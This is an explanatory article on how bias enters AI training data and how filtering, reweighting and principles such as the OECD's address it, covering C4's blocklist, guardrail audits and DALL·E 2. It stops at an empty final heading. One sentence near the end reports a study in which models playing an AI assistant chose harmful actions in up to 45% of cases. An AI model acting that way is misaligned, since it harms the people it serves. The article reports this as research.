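# Reducing bias in AI training data, and how responsible-AI principles reach developers and deployers

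## How bias enters training data, and what responsible-AI principles say

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it systematically treats or portrays some groups of people differently from others. Much of this bias comes from the system's training data. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and the model learns its stereotypes along with its grammar and facts. Image generators and hiring tools learn similarly from examples. Engineers have tried to reduce bias by changing the training data. Governments, companies and international bodies began with general principles such as fairness, and later wrote some of them into company rules, laws and contracts.

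### From web crawl to training set

Most developers do not publish their models' training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does so for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by automated programs. Extracting the plain text gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then filtered these with rules, word lists and classifiers, removing spam, adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

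Deduplication came next. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, and many more were near-copies that differed only in a header or footer. Removing them left 9.7 billion documents. The team sorted these by topic and quality score, then decided how much of each group to use. In their example, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times. They also raised the share of science and software pages because small trial models did better on tests with that mix. Making some items count more than others is called reweighting, and the team used it to improve test scores rather than fairness. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start, along with academic papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles.

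Other developers follow much the same steps but filter differently. *CuraWeb* (2026), also an English-only collection, removed exact duplicates before applying its blocklist, and went from 184.9 billion documents to 39.1 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept only English and Chinese pages and added a classifier for sensitive content.

No step in the Olmo pipeline sorts pages by gender, religion, ethnicity or any other sensitive attribute (a characteristic used to compare groups), but the steps still affect whose writing the model is trained on. An English-only rule removes most of what people outside English-speaking countries have written about themselves. The Olmo quality classifier was trained on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of "good" text, so it presumably favours pages in that style, whoever tends to write them. *Reflections and New Directions for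 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition of a quality filter among the places where developers' own values enter a model, often without anyone stating them.

Training happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, runs on the general mix. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, often of example questions and good answers, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and all training after the base model at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The later data can influence the model more than their size suggests, because they teach it how to answer people. They are also easier to inspect, since a developer can read a fair sample of a fine-tuning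 set but nobody can meaningfully do that with 5.93 trillion tokens.

Models now write a growing share of training text. One reason, according to Yu and Xiong's *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), is that the supply of human writing falls far short of what larger models need. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page as, for example, a list of questions and answers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of machine-written text, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web pages. In Olmo 3's short training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens come from sources that its team labels synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on machine-written text, which was generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

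This method lets developers choose the source documents, but it also multiplies any flaws in their selection. The Wikipedia-based pipeline amplifies every source passage a hundredfold, and people missing from the chosen articles remain missing from the generated text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how training on synthetic text also pulls a model's output towards the most common patterns, an effect that compounds when each generation of models learns from the last. If the same happens to descriptions of people, male nurses, for example, would become rarer in each round. That is an extrapolation, and the loss of variety may be avoidable. Yu and Xiong saw no such collapse when they rewarded their generators for staying faithful to the source.

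### Data bias and model bias

Data bias is a property of a dataset that can make a model trained on it treat groups of people differently. Model bias is a systematic difference in how the trained model treats or portrays those groups. Counting examples in the dataset can reveal data bias without training a model, but finding model bias requires testing the model.

Data bias comes in two types that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a developer has two sets of 100 photo captions, and each caption describes one pilot or one nurse. The developer's target is equal numbers of men and women.

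| Invented set | Male pilots | Male nurses | Female pilots | Female nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided set | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Sorted set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

The lopsided set has 80 men and only 20 women. This is representation bias, which means that some groups appear more or less often than the target. Gender doesn't predict job in this set, because half of the men and half of the women are pilots. The sorted set has 50 men and 50 women, which meets the target exactly, but nine in ten of the men are pilots and nine in ten of the women are nurses. This is association bias, a statistical link between a group and something else in the data.

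The two sets need different repairs. The developer can balance the lopsided set by counting every caption of a woman four times. Doing the same to the sorted set would make it worse, because women would outnumber men four to one and nearly all of them would still be nurses. To fix that set, the developer has to give extra weight to the ten unusual captions or write more like them. Researchers who balance image-and-text data have turned both ideas into formulas.

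Choosing a target requires judgement. It could be equal numbers of women and men, or the actual share of women among pilots. Most pilots are men, so a set of captions can be an accurate sample of the world and still have a strong association bias. Counting can't determine whether to correct that bias, because the answer depends on what the model is for.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Large Language Models*, reviewed about 200 papers, none later than August 2024, and found both types in real text. Men may be over-represented in material about leadership and science, while women appear more often in caregiving roles. The review also describes sources of bias that counting captions would miss. Text from a few countries reflects those countries' norms, and older text reflects older attitudes. Models tested in Arabic settings have preferred Western names and things to Arab ones.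 Splitting text into tokens can also introduce bias, which better-balanced captions would not fix. Common methods break rare names and words into more fragments, and the same content can take far more tokens in one language than in another.

Training can soften or exaggerate a bias in the data. A model that reproduced the sorted set exactly would write "he" for nine pilots in ten, but a trained model might do so more or less often. A cleaner dataset is therefore not enough to show that a model is fairer.

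### Harms, and how researchers measure bias

Researchers commonly divide the harm from biased systems into two kinds. Harms of allocation affect who gets something, such as a job, a loan or a place in hospital. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, cite a recruitment system at Amazon that systematically discriminated against women. Harms of representation occur when a system depicts people in ways that stereotype, insult or erase them. An image generator that draws every doctor as a man repeats a stereotype to each user and erases female doctors, even though it doesn't directly deny anyone a job.

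Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Guo and colleagues cite research in which tools for detecting hate speech flagged African American English as offensive more often than standard English. This insults the speakers, and if a website acts on the flags, it also takes away their chance to be heard. Ziems and colleagues list another category, quality-of-service harms, in which a system works less well for some people.

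Researchers measure model bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that they can run on any model. Two of the best known, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, come from New York University. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype while the other breaks it, for example by naming a different group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%, which indicates no overall preference.

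BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, uses questions to test models for bias. An item in its style might describe an old man and a young man at a bank's computer terminal, then ask which of them needed help. The story doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right response is "cannot tell." A model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. A second version of the story adds the missing fact, for instance that the young man was stuck. This version detects models that stick to the stereotype despite contrary evidence, as well as models that answer "cannot tell" to everything.

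A model could score 50% on CrowS-Pairs and still be prejudiced, because opposite prejudices can cancel out across the pairs. Both benchmarks rest largely on American stereotypes in English, and neither tests what happens when an employer uses a model to sort real applications. That requires a bias audit, which tests whether a system's results differ between groups and is often done by an outsider.

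### Three places to intervene

Bias can be tackled in the data, in the training, or in the finished model's output. Work on the data includes filtering, reweighting and rewriting it. Developers can also leave the data alone and change how training rewards the model, for example by penalizing it for treating groups differently. Once the model is trained, a second program can check or rewrite its output, or steer the model as it writes.

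Guo and colleagues see a drawback in each of three approaches to reducing bias. Training sets are too large and varied to clean completely. Changes to training often make the model somewhat less accurate. Corrections to the output require extra computation and may leave the cause of the bias in place. The choice also depends on access, because an organisation that rents a finished model can usually reach only its output.

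### What the principles contain

While engineers worked on datasets, institutions were writing principles for AI in general. The best-known come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that produces economic research and common standards. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which met four times from that September. Ministers adopted the result in May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The original 42 signatories were the 36 member countries of the time and six others, including Argentina and Brazil, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts 47 adherents.

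The Recommendation, which the OECD revised in 2023 and 2024, has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's AI principles list fairness in the same sentence as non-discrimination, dignity, privacy, social justice, labour rights and several other values. "Harmful bias" appears under accountability, as one of the risks that organisations should manage throughout a system's life. The OECD also asks governments to consider investing in representative open datasets. The principles do not define a fair result or provide a test for one. They carry no penalty, since OECD recommendations are not legally binding. They are a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best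 to follow them.

Jafari and colleagues cite a count of more than 160 sets of ethical principles from governments, industry and universities. They also cite an earlier analysis that found such principles converging on five values: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, justice, and explicability, which is roughly the ability to explain a system and answer for it. Ziems and colleagues draw on a different survey and also name justice, or fairness, as a recurring theme, along with transparency, privacy and safety.

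People who all endorse justice differ a good deal in how they would implement it, as Ziems and colleagues note. In the case of pilots and nurses, one person's fair dataset has equal numbers of men and women, while another's matches the workforce. A principle is a general commitment without specific actions attached, whereas a requirement is a specific duty whose fulfilment someone can check, such as testing a hiring tool every year and publishing the result. Governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the OECD principles by May 2023, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, but that count does not show how many of the initiatives contain requirements. Jafari and colleagues are among those who see a persistent gap between principles and practice.

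### Developers and deployers

The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors" according to their roles, and two roles matter most for bias. A developer, which European Union law calls a "provider", builds an AI system or substantially changes one. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or decisions. For example, a software company that builds and sells a program to rank job applications is a developer, and a supermarket chain that uses the program to choose whom to interview is a deployer.

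The meaning of "deploying" varies between documents. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for companies, divides businesses into those that supply inputs such as data and computing power, those that design, develop, deploy and operate systems, and those that use them. "Deploying" there includes releasing a system to others, so the supermarket would count as a user. The OECD expects all three groups to look for harm that they cause or contribute to, and asks users to weigh the risks of AI against the other risks in their business.

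The developer of the ranking program chooses the training data, the filters and the training method, and can run benchmarks before the sale. It cannot choose who applies to the supermarket, and it may never learn who got an interview. The supermarket knows who got an interview, so it can compare the results for men and women. It can also change the passing score, have a person review rejections, or stop using the program. But it cannot alter the pretraining data, and normally it cannot inspect them.

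Many programs of this kind now run on a general model from a third company, so the software company has no access to the pretraining data either. A supermarket that fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions would take on part of the developer's role, and if those decisions favoured men, it would add a data bias of its own.

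## Filtering harmful text out of web data

Developers who want a less offensive model often start by deleting offensive text from its pretraining data. They mostly use either a blocklist of forbidden words or a toxicity classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or obscene. Both depend on wording, which differs between groups, so a filter meant to remove insults and pornography can also remove what minorities write about themselves.

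### How a blocklist and a classifier decide

A blocklist needs no training. The program compares each word on a page with the list and deletes the whole page if any word matches, regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning. If "sex" is on the list, the program removes a hospital's advice about sex after a heart attack along with the pornography. But it keeps a rant about sending all foreigners home if the rant contains no slurs.

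To train a toxicity classifier, annotators read comments and mark the toxic ones, and the program learns which wording tends to go with that mark. It then gives any new text a score from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter deletes every page that scores above it. The best-known classifier is Perspective, from the Google unit Jigsaw. It learned from forum comments that annotators had checked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups.

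Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, which gives developers wide discretion. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied Perspective to C4, a large web dataset, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. A threshold of 0.9 removed about 5% of the data, and 0.3 removed 39%.

A classifier can consider context, so it would probably keep the hospital's advice. Its labels also reflect its annotators' judgement. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic, and they use "toxic" only to mean that the classifier labels the text that way, whether or not a human reader would agree.

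### What C4's blocklist removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an early and well-studied example of using a blocklist to filter a large dataset. Google researchers built it from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and trained a model called T5 on it. They kept English pages with at least five sentences and deleted every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a wrong match makes the user type a few more letters rather than removing a whole page from a dataset.

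*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

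Most of the deleted text was not pornography. The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages with terms for sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages with any other identity terms the team checked. The researchers also read what they describe as a random sample of 50 deleted pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

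The team then estimated how much of each dialect of English the blocklist had removed. They could not know who had written each page, so they identified dialects with a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on American census data. The blocklist had deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the model calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

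These rates apply to very little text. African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages after filtering and, judging by the deletion rate, would have made up about 0.11% without the blocklist. The blocklist therefore worsened an existing representation bias, but removing it would have corrected little of that bias. The rest of the gap must come from the web itself, C4's other filters, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer pages.

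Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web data. They expected models trained on C4 to work less well for the people whose text was missing, but did not train models to test this. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods for reducing toxicity in models, including data filters, made the models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities. They also mention work on images in which filtering introduced new biases.

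Filtering also left association bias in C4. The team tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, with 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities and made the model pick one. The questions came in pairs, one unflattering (such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver) and one flattering. The model leaned in favour of Jewish people and against Arabs. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers point out that this correlation does not prove that the text caused the model's preference. But a blocklist could hardly remove such a pattern, because it builds up from ordinary words over a huge number of paragraphs.

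Such filters also miss some of the text they target. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* cites a *Washington Post* investigation that counted over 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the blocklist. The newspaper also found text from white supremacist and anti-trans sites.

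### An audit of filters and guardrails

Developers have since added classifiers to their pipelines, and they also run guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools treat groups more evenly. They searched 102,727 English documents from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl for sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Some sentences used a word such as "transgender" or "Mexican". Others named a person whose gender and birthplace the team could look up in Wikidata, a public database.

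The audit covers four pretraining filters. Two are word lists: C4's blocklist, labeled Shutterstock in the audit, and Hatebase, which consists mainly of racist and misogynist slurs. The other two are classifiers, one from the open dataset Dolma and one called HateBERT, which was trained on text from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The three guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

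| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the blocklist used for C4. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The guardrails' results also resemble the blocklist's, especially those of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so sexual vocabulary may explain much of the difference between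 groups.

The regional differences are larger. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europeans and 95.9% of those mentioning Central Americans. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, and the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. These numbers need caution because the audit does not give the size of each regional group, only a total of 9,975 sentences across 17 regions and a minimum of 50 for any region analysed. The Central American group must contain at least about 400 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them. But the group's figures are still weak evidence of how filters treat the region in general, because the sentences could come from a few websites. C4's blocklist is a list of sexual words, and a rate of 99.3% looks more like dating or pornography sites than ordinary writing about Guatemala.

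A more basic problem is that, by the audit's description, all the rates in the table come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They don't measure the share of all sentences about transgender people that a filter would delete, and this selection alone can create a difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention each of two groups, and a blocklist flags 50 in each set. The other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group but only 15 more about the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 50% for the first group and 77% for the second, although it treated them identically.

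The published numbers do not quite fit that description either. If at least one filter had flagged each sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77.3%. Either the selection or the scoring must have worked differently from the description. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their size.

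To look for harmful content that the filters had missed, the team also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Over two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe classifications concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is built to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters do target.

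The guardrails classified those sentences as harmful, but the audit's human annotators usually disagreed with the guardrails. Two linguistics students each read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove the document, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They wanted to keep some text for its practical information, such as a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. They also wanted to preserve political views and first-person accounts of discrimination.

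The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both usually chose to keep the text, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. The team had also picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate for filtered text in general. The students were undergraduate interns judging text about groups they may not belong to, and Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass. It is good evidence that filters delete text that some careful readers would keep, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

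### The case for keeping toxic text

Removing too much text might be acceptable if filtering made models much better. Longpre and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of filtering. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on differently filtered versions of C4, starting from a copy made without the blocklist. These models were small even for 2023 and hadn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

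The team measured how often each model produced toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning, and how well it answered questions on unrelated subjects. The table shows the percentage change relative to the model trained on unfiltered data. In the first row, the filter removed the pages with the lowest toxicity scores instead of the highest.

| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
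|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |

At the strictest threshold, filtering halved toxic output and cut the share of toxic replies to prompts about gender, race and religion from 3.9% to 1.2%. The model also became worse at recognising abuse, which matters because websites use language models as moderators. It became slightly worse at answering questions too, though this may simply be because it had less training data. The blocklist removed nearly as much text as the classifier at the 0.5 threshold but reduced toxic output less, so developers who decide to filter have some reason to prefer the classifier.

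The team used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. They also trained each model only once. Filters can also have unpredictable effects. When the team instead filtered C4 for quality, keeping the 91% of the text that most resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, the models answered questions better but produced 7.3% more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since the team found that they scored high on quality but also contained a lot of profanity and sexual content.

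Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let models learn to recognise toxicity in pretraining and then suppress toxic output by other means. Li, Chen and colleagues tested a strong version of that idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models on each mixture.

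Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of concept *i*, as a vector of length one, then its entanglement is

*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|

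The measure is the largest overlap between one concept's direction in the model and any other concept's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for two directions on the same line. A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along almost the same line as a harmless concept. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage the harmless concept too.

Li and colleagues first checked this in a toy model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap dropped sharply when the data included more of them. In the real models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the internal activity. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The difference is small, but the model trained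 on 4chan data also had more parts that detected toxicity especially well, and the next step relies on those parts.

In that step, called steering, a program adjusts the 30 parts of the model that detect toxicity best, moving their activity away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The team compared steering with a polite instruction in the prompt and with fine-tuning the model, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). They used prompts from Toxigen, a dataset that includes hostile text about 13 demographic groups, and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

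| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, although the difference was small for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering badly hurt the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, so its score of 2.6 is less useful than it looks. Weak steering, the better comparison, made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage to its predictions. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, then shrank as that share grew.

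Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but one small model and one forum are too little evidence for that claim. The advantage also depends on the treatment. Anyone who obtains the 4chan model without it, or removes it, has a more toxic model than one trained without 4chan text. The score averages results from prompts about many groups, so it doesn't measure whether the model treats them alike. The experiment shows that a filter's effect on a raw model can be the opposite of its effect on the finished one, so developers should test filters both before and after the later training.

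Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a broadly similar result for a different problem, models that choose harmful actions when playing an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out text about AI with a blocklist cut such choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of AI behaving well cut them to 9%.

### Training on everything

Toxicity is only one reason to filter. Developers discard most of the web because they consider it low in quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a model needs such quality filters at all. They drew random samples of Common Crawl, which they call pools, ranging from about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest pool they compared unfiltered text with the output of five common filters:

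| Filter | Share of the text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| No heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on repeated passes over each version and measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. At 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher loss than nearly every filtered version, however long the training ran. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered pool gave lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training. Sufficiently large models even improved when the team added pages with their words shuffled into random order. This is probably because a large model can separate the useful text from the rubbish,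 while a small one lacks the capacity.

The computing power needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows with the size of the pool. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb-filtered text after one pass over the smallest pool, but needed about ten passes over the largest. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and forecast that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. Two ways of fitting the trend gave nearly the same answer, but both extrapolate from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. The team expects filtering to remain useful until developers have enough computing power for around 10^30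 operations.

Mohri and colleagues measured prediction loss, not bias. Their result weakens the argument that developers must discard most of the web to get a capable model, which is one excuse for filters that also remove minority writing. It does not show that a model trained on unfiltered text is fairer. They measured loss on three collections of mostly clean English text, so the experiment can't show whether people who write in other languages or dialects would be better off. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning, where a developer might correct some of the damage.

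Scale alone also probably won't remove stereotypes. Mohri and colleagues think that large models can ignore irrelevant text but not consistently wrong text. If a model's training data names Copenhagen as the capital of France often enough, the model will learn that. In a brief check on topics such as astronomy and religion, they found far more pages supporting the right answer than contradicting it, so more text should help with facts like these. Association bias has no similar majority of text to correct it. If most sentences about pilots use "he", a model with a lower loss will have learned that pattern more exactly.

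## How an image filter made DALL·E 2 more biased

Filters on web text remove some groups' writing more than others', and in 2022 OpenAI found a similar problem with images. The company had just begun previewing DALL·E 2, a program that draws an image from a written description, or prompt. OpenAI's engineers had filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data, and the filter removed more images of women than of men. They partly corrected the imbalance by reweighting the remaining images.

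### A filter tuned to miss very little

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To find the violent and sexual ones, its engineers built classifiers, starting with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep in each category. People then checked images that a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, and training on their corrections reduced its false alarms. The engineers also searched for images similar to those it had wrongly let through, and people labelled these too.

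The engineers set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this meant deleting many good ones. They reasoned that training a model on more data later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break the company's content rules.

To test the filters, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent material, as intended. But when the engineers entered the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

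OpenAI suggested two explanations. Even if the original data had about as many women as men, the web may show women in sexualised settings more often, so an accurate filter would still remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more readily than similar pictures of men. A better classifier would solve only the second problem.

The filters used only the images, so the engineers could check their effect separately by counting selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, about 91 uses of "woman" would remain for every 100 of "man". That change seems too small to explain why nearly all the female chief executives disappeared. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from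 others, or the model may have amplified the imbalance.

Filters for quality can have similar effects. Many developers select training images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this method on a large public collection and found that it excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. The filter also favoured data from Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded most were already under-represented.

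### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI explained its fix with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. That leaves 25 dogs and 50 cats, and a model trained on them would probably draw twice as many cats as dogs. The developer can correct this by doubling the training loss, the penalty for the model's errors, on every dog picture, which has the same effect as including each one twice.

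A real dataset has too many kinds of picture for anyone to set the weights by hand. The company therefore adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. Its engineers took equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a new classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. If *p* is the estimated probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, its weight is

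*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

An image with *p* = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. In the cats and dogs example, dogs are half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, so *p* is 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For cats, *p* is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

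The engineers deliberately kept this classifier weak by building it from a small CLIP model with one simple layer added. A very powerful classifier might learn to reproduce the filter's decisions exactly. It would then give the same weight to every image the filter had kept, and dogs would stay outnumbered. A weaker classifier can't predict which dogs the filter would delete, but it can detect that dogs have become rarer.

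The weights are accurate only if the probabilities are, so Choi and colleagues advise checking that the classifier is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 should come from the dataset in question. Errors in *p* matter most when *p* is high, where raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the weight from 4 to 9.

OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, and the model's pictures for the prompts that had revealed the problem became much closer to the unfiltered model's. The engineers also repeated the caption count, this time weighting each word by the weight of its image. The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, and most of the other words they checked improved as well.

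This was a success by a limited standard. Choi and colleagues had designed the method to make a biased dataset more closely resemble a smaller, more representative one. OpenAI used it to make its filtered data more closely resemble its own unfiltered data, which was also biased, so even at best the model would still draw more male than female chief executives. The company left the separate task of balancing the data towards a chosen target for later work.

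The caption count is also only a proxy. Many captions don't mention gender, and the count describes the training data, not the pictures the model generates. OpenAI didn't report how many women appeared in those pictures after the repair. Weights also can't restore the variety that filtering removes. If a filter deletes most photographs of women playing sport, the weights only make the model train more on the few that remain.

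### Changing the prompt instead of the data

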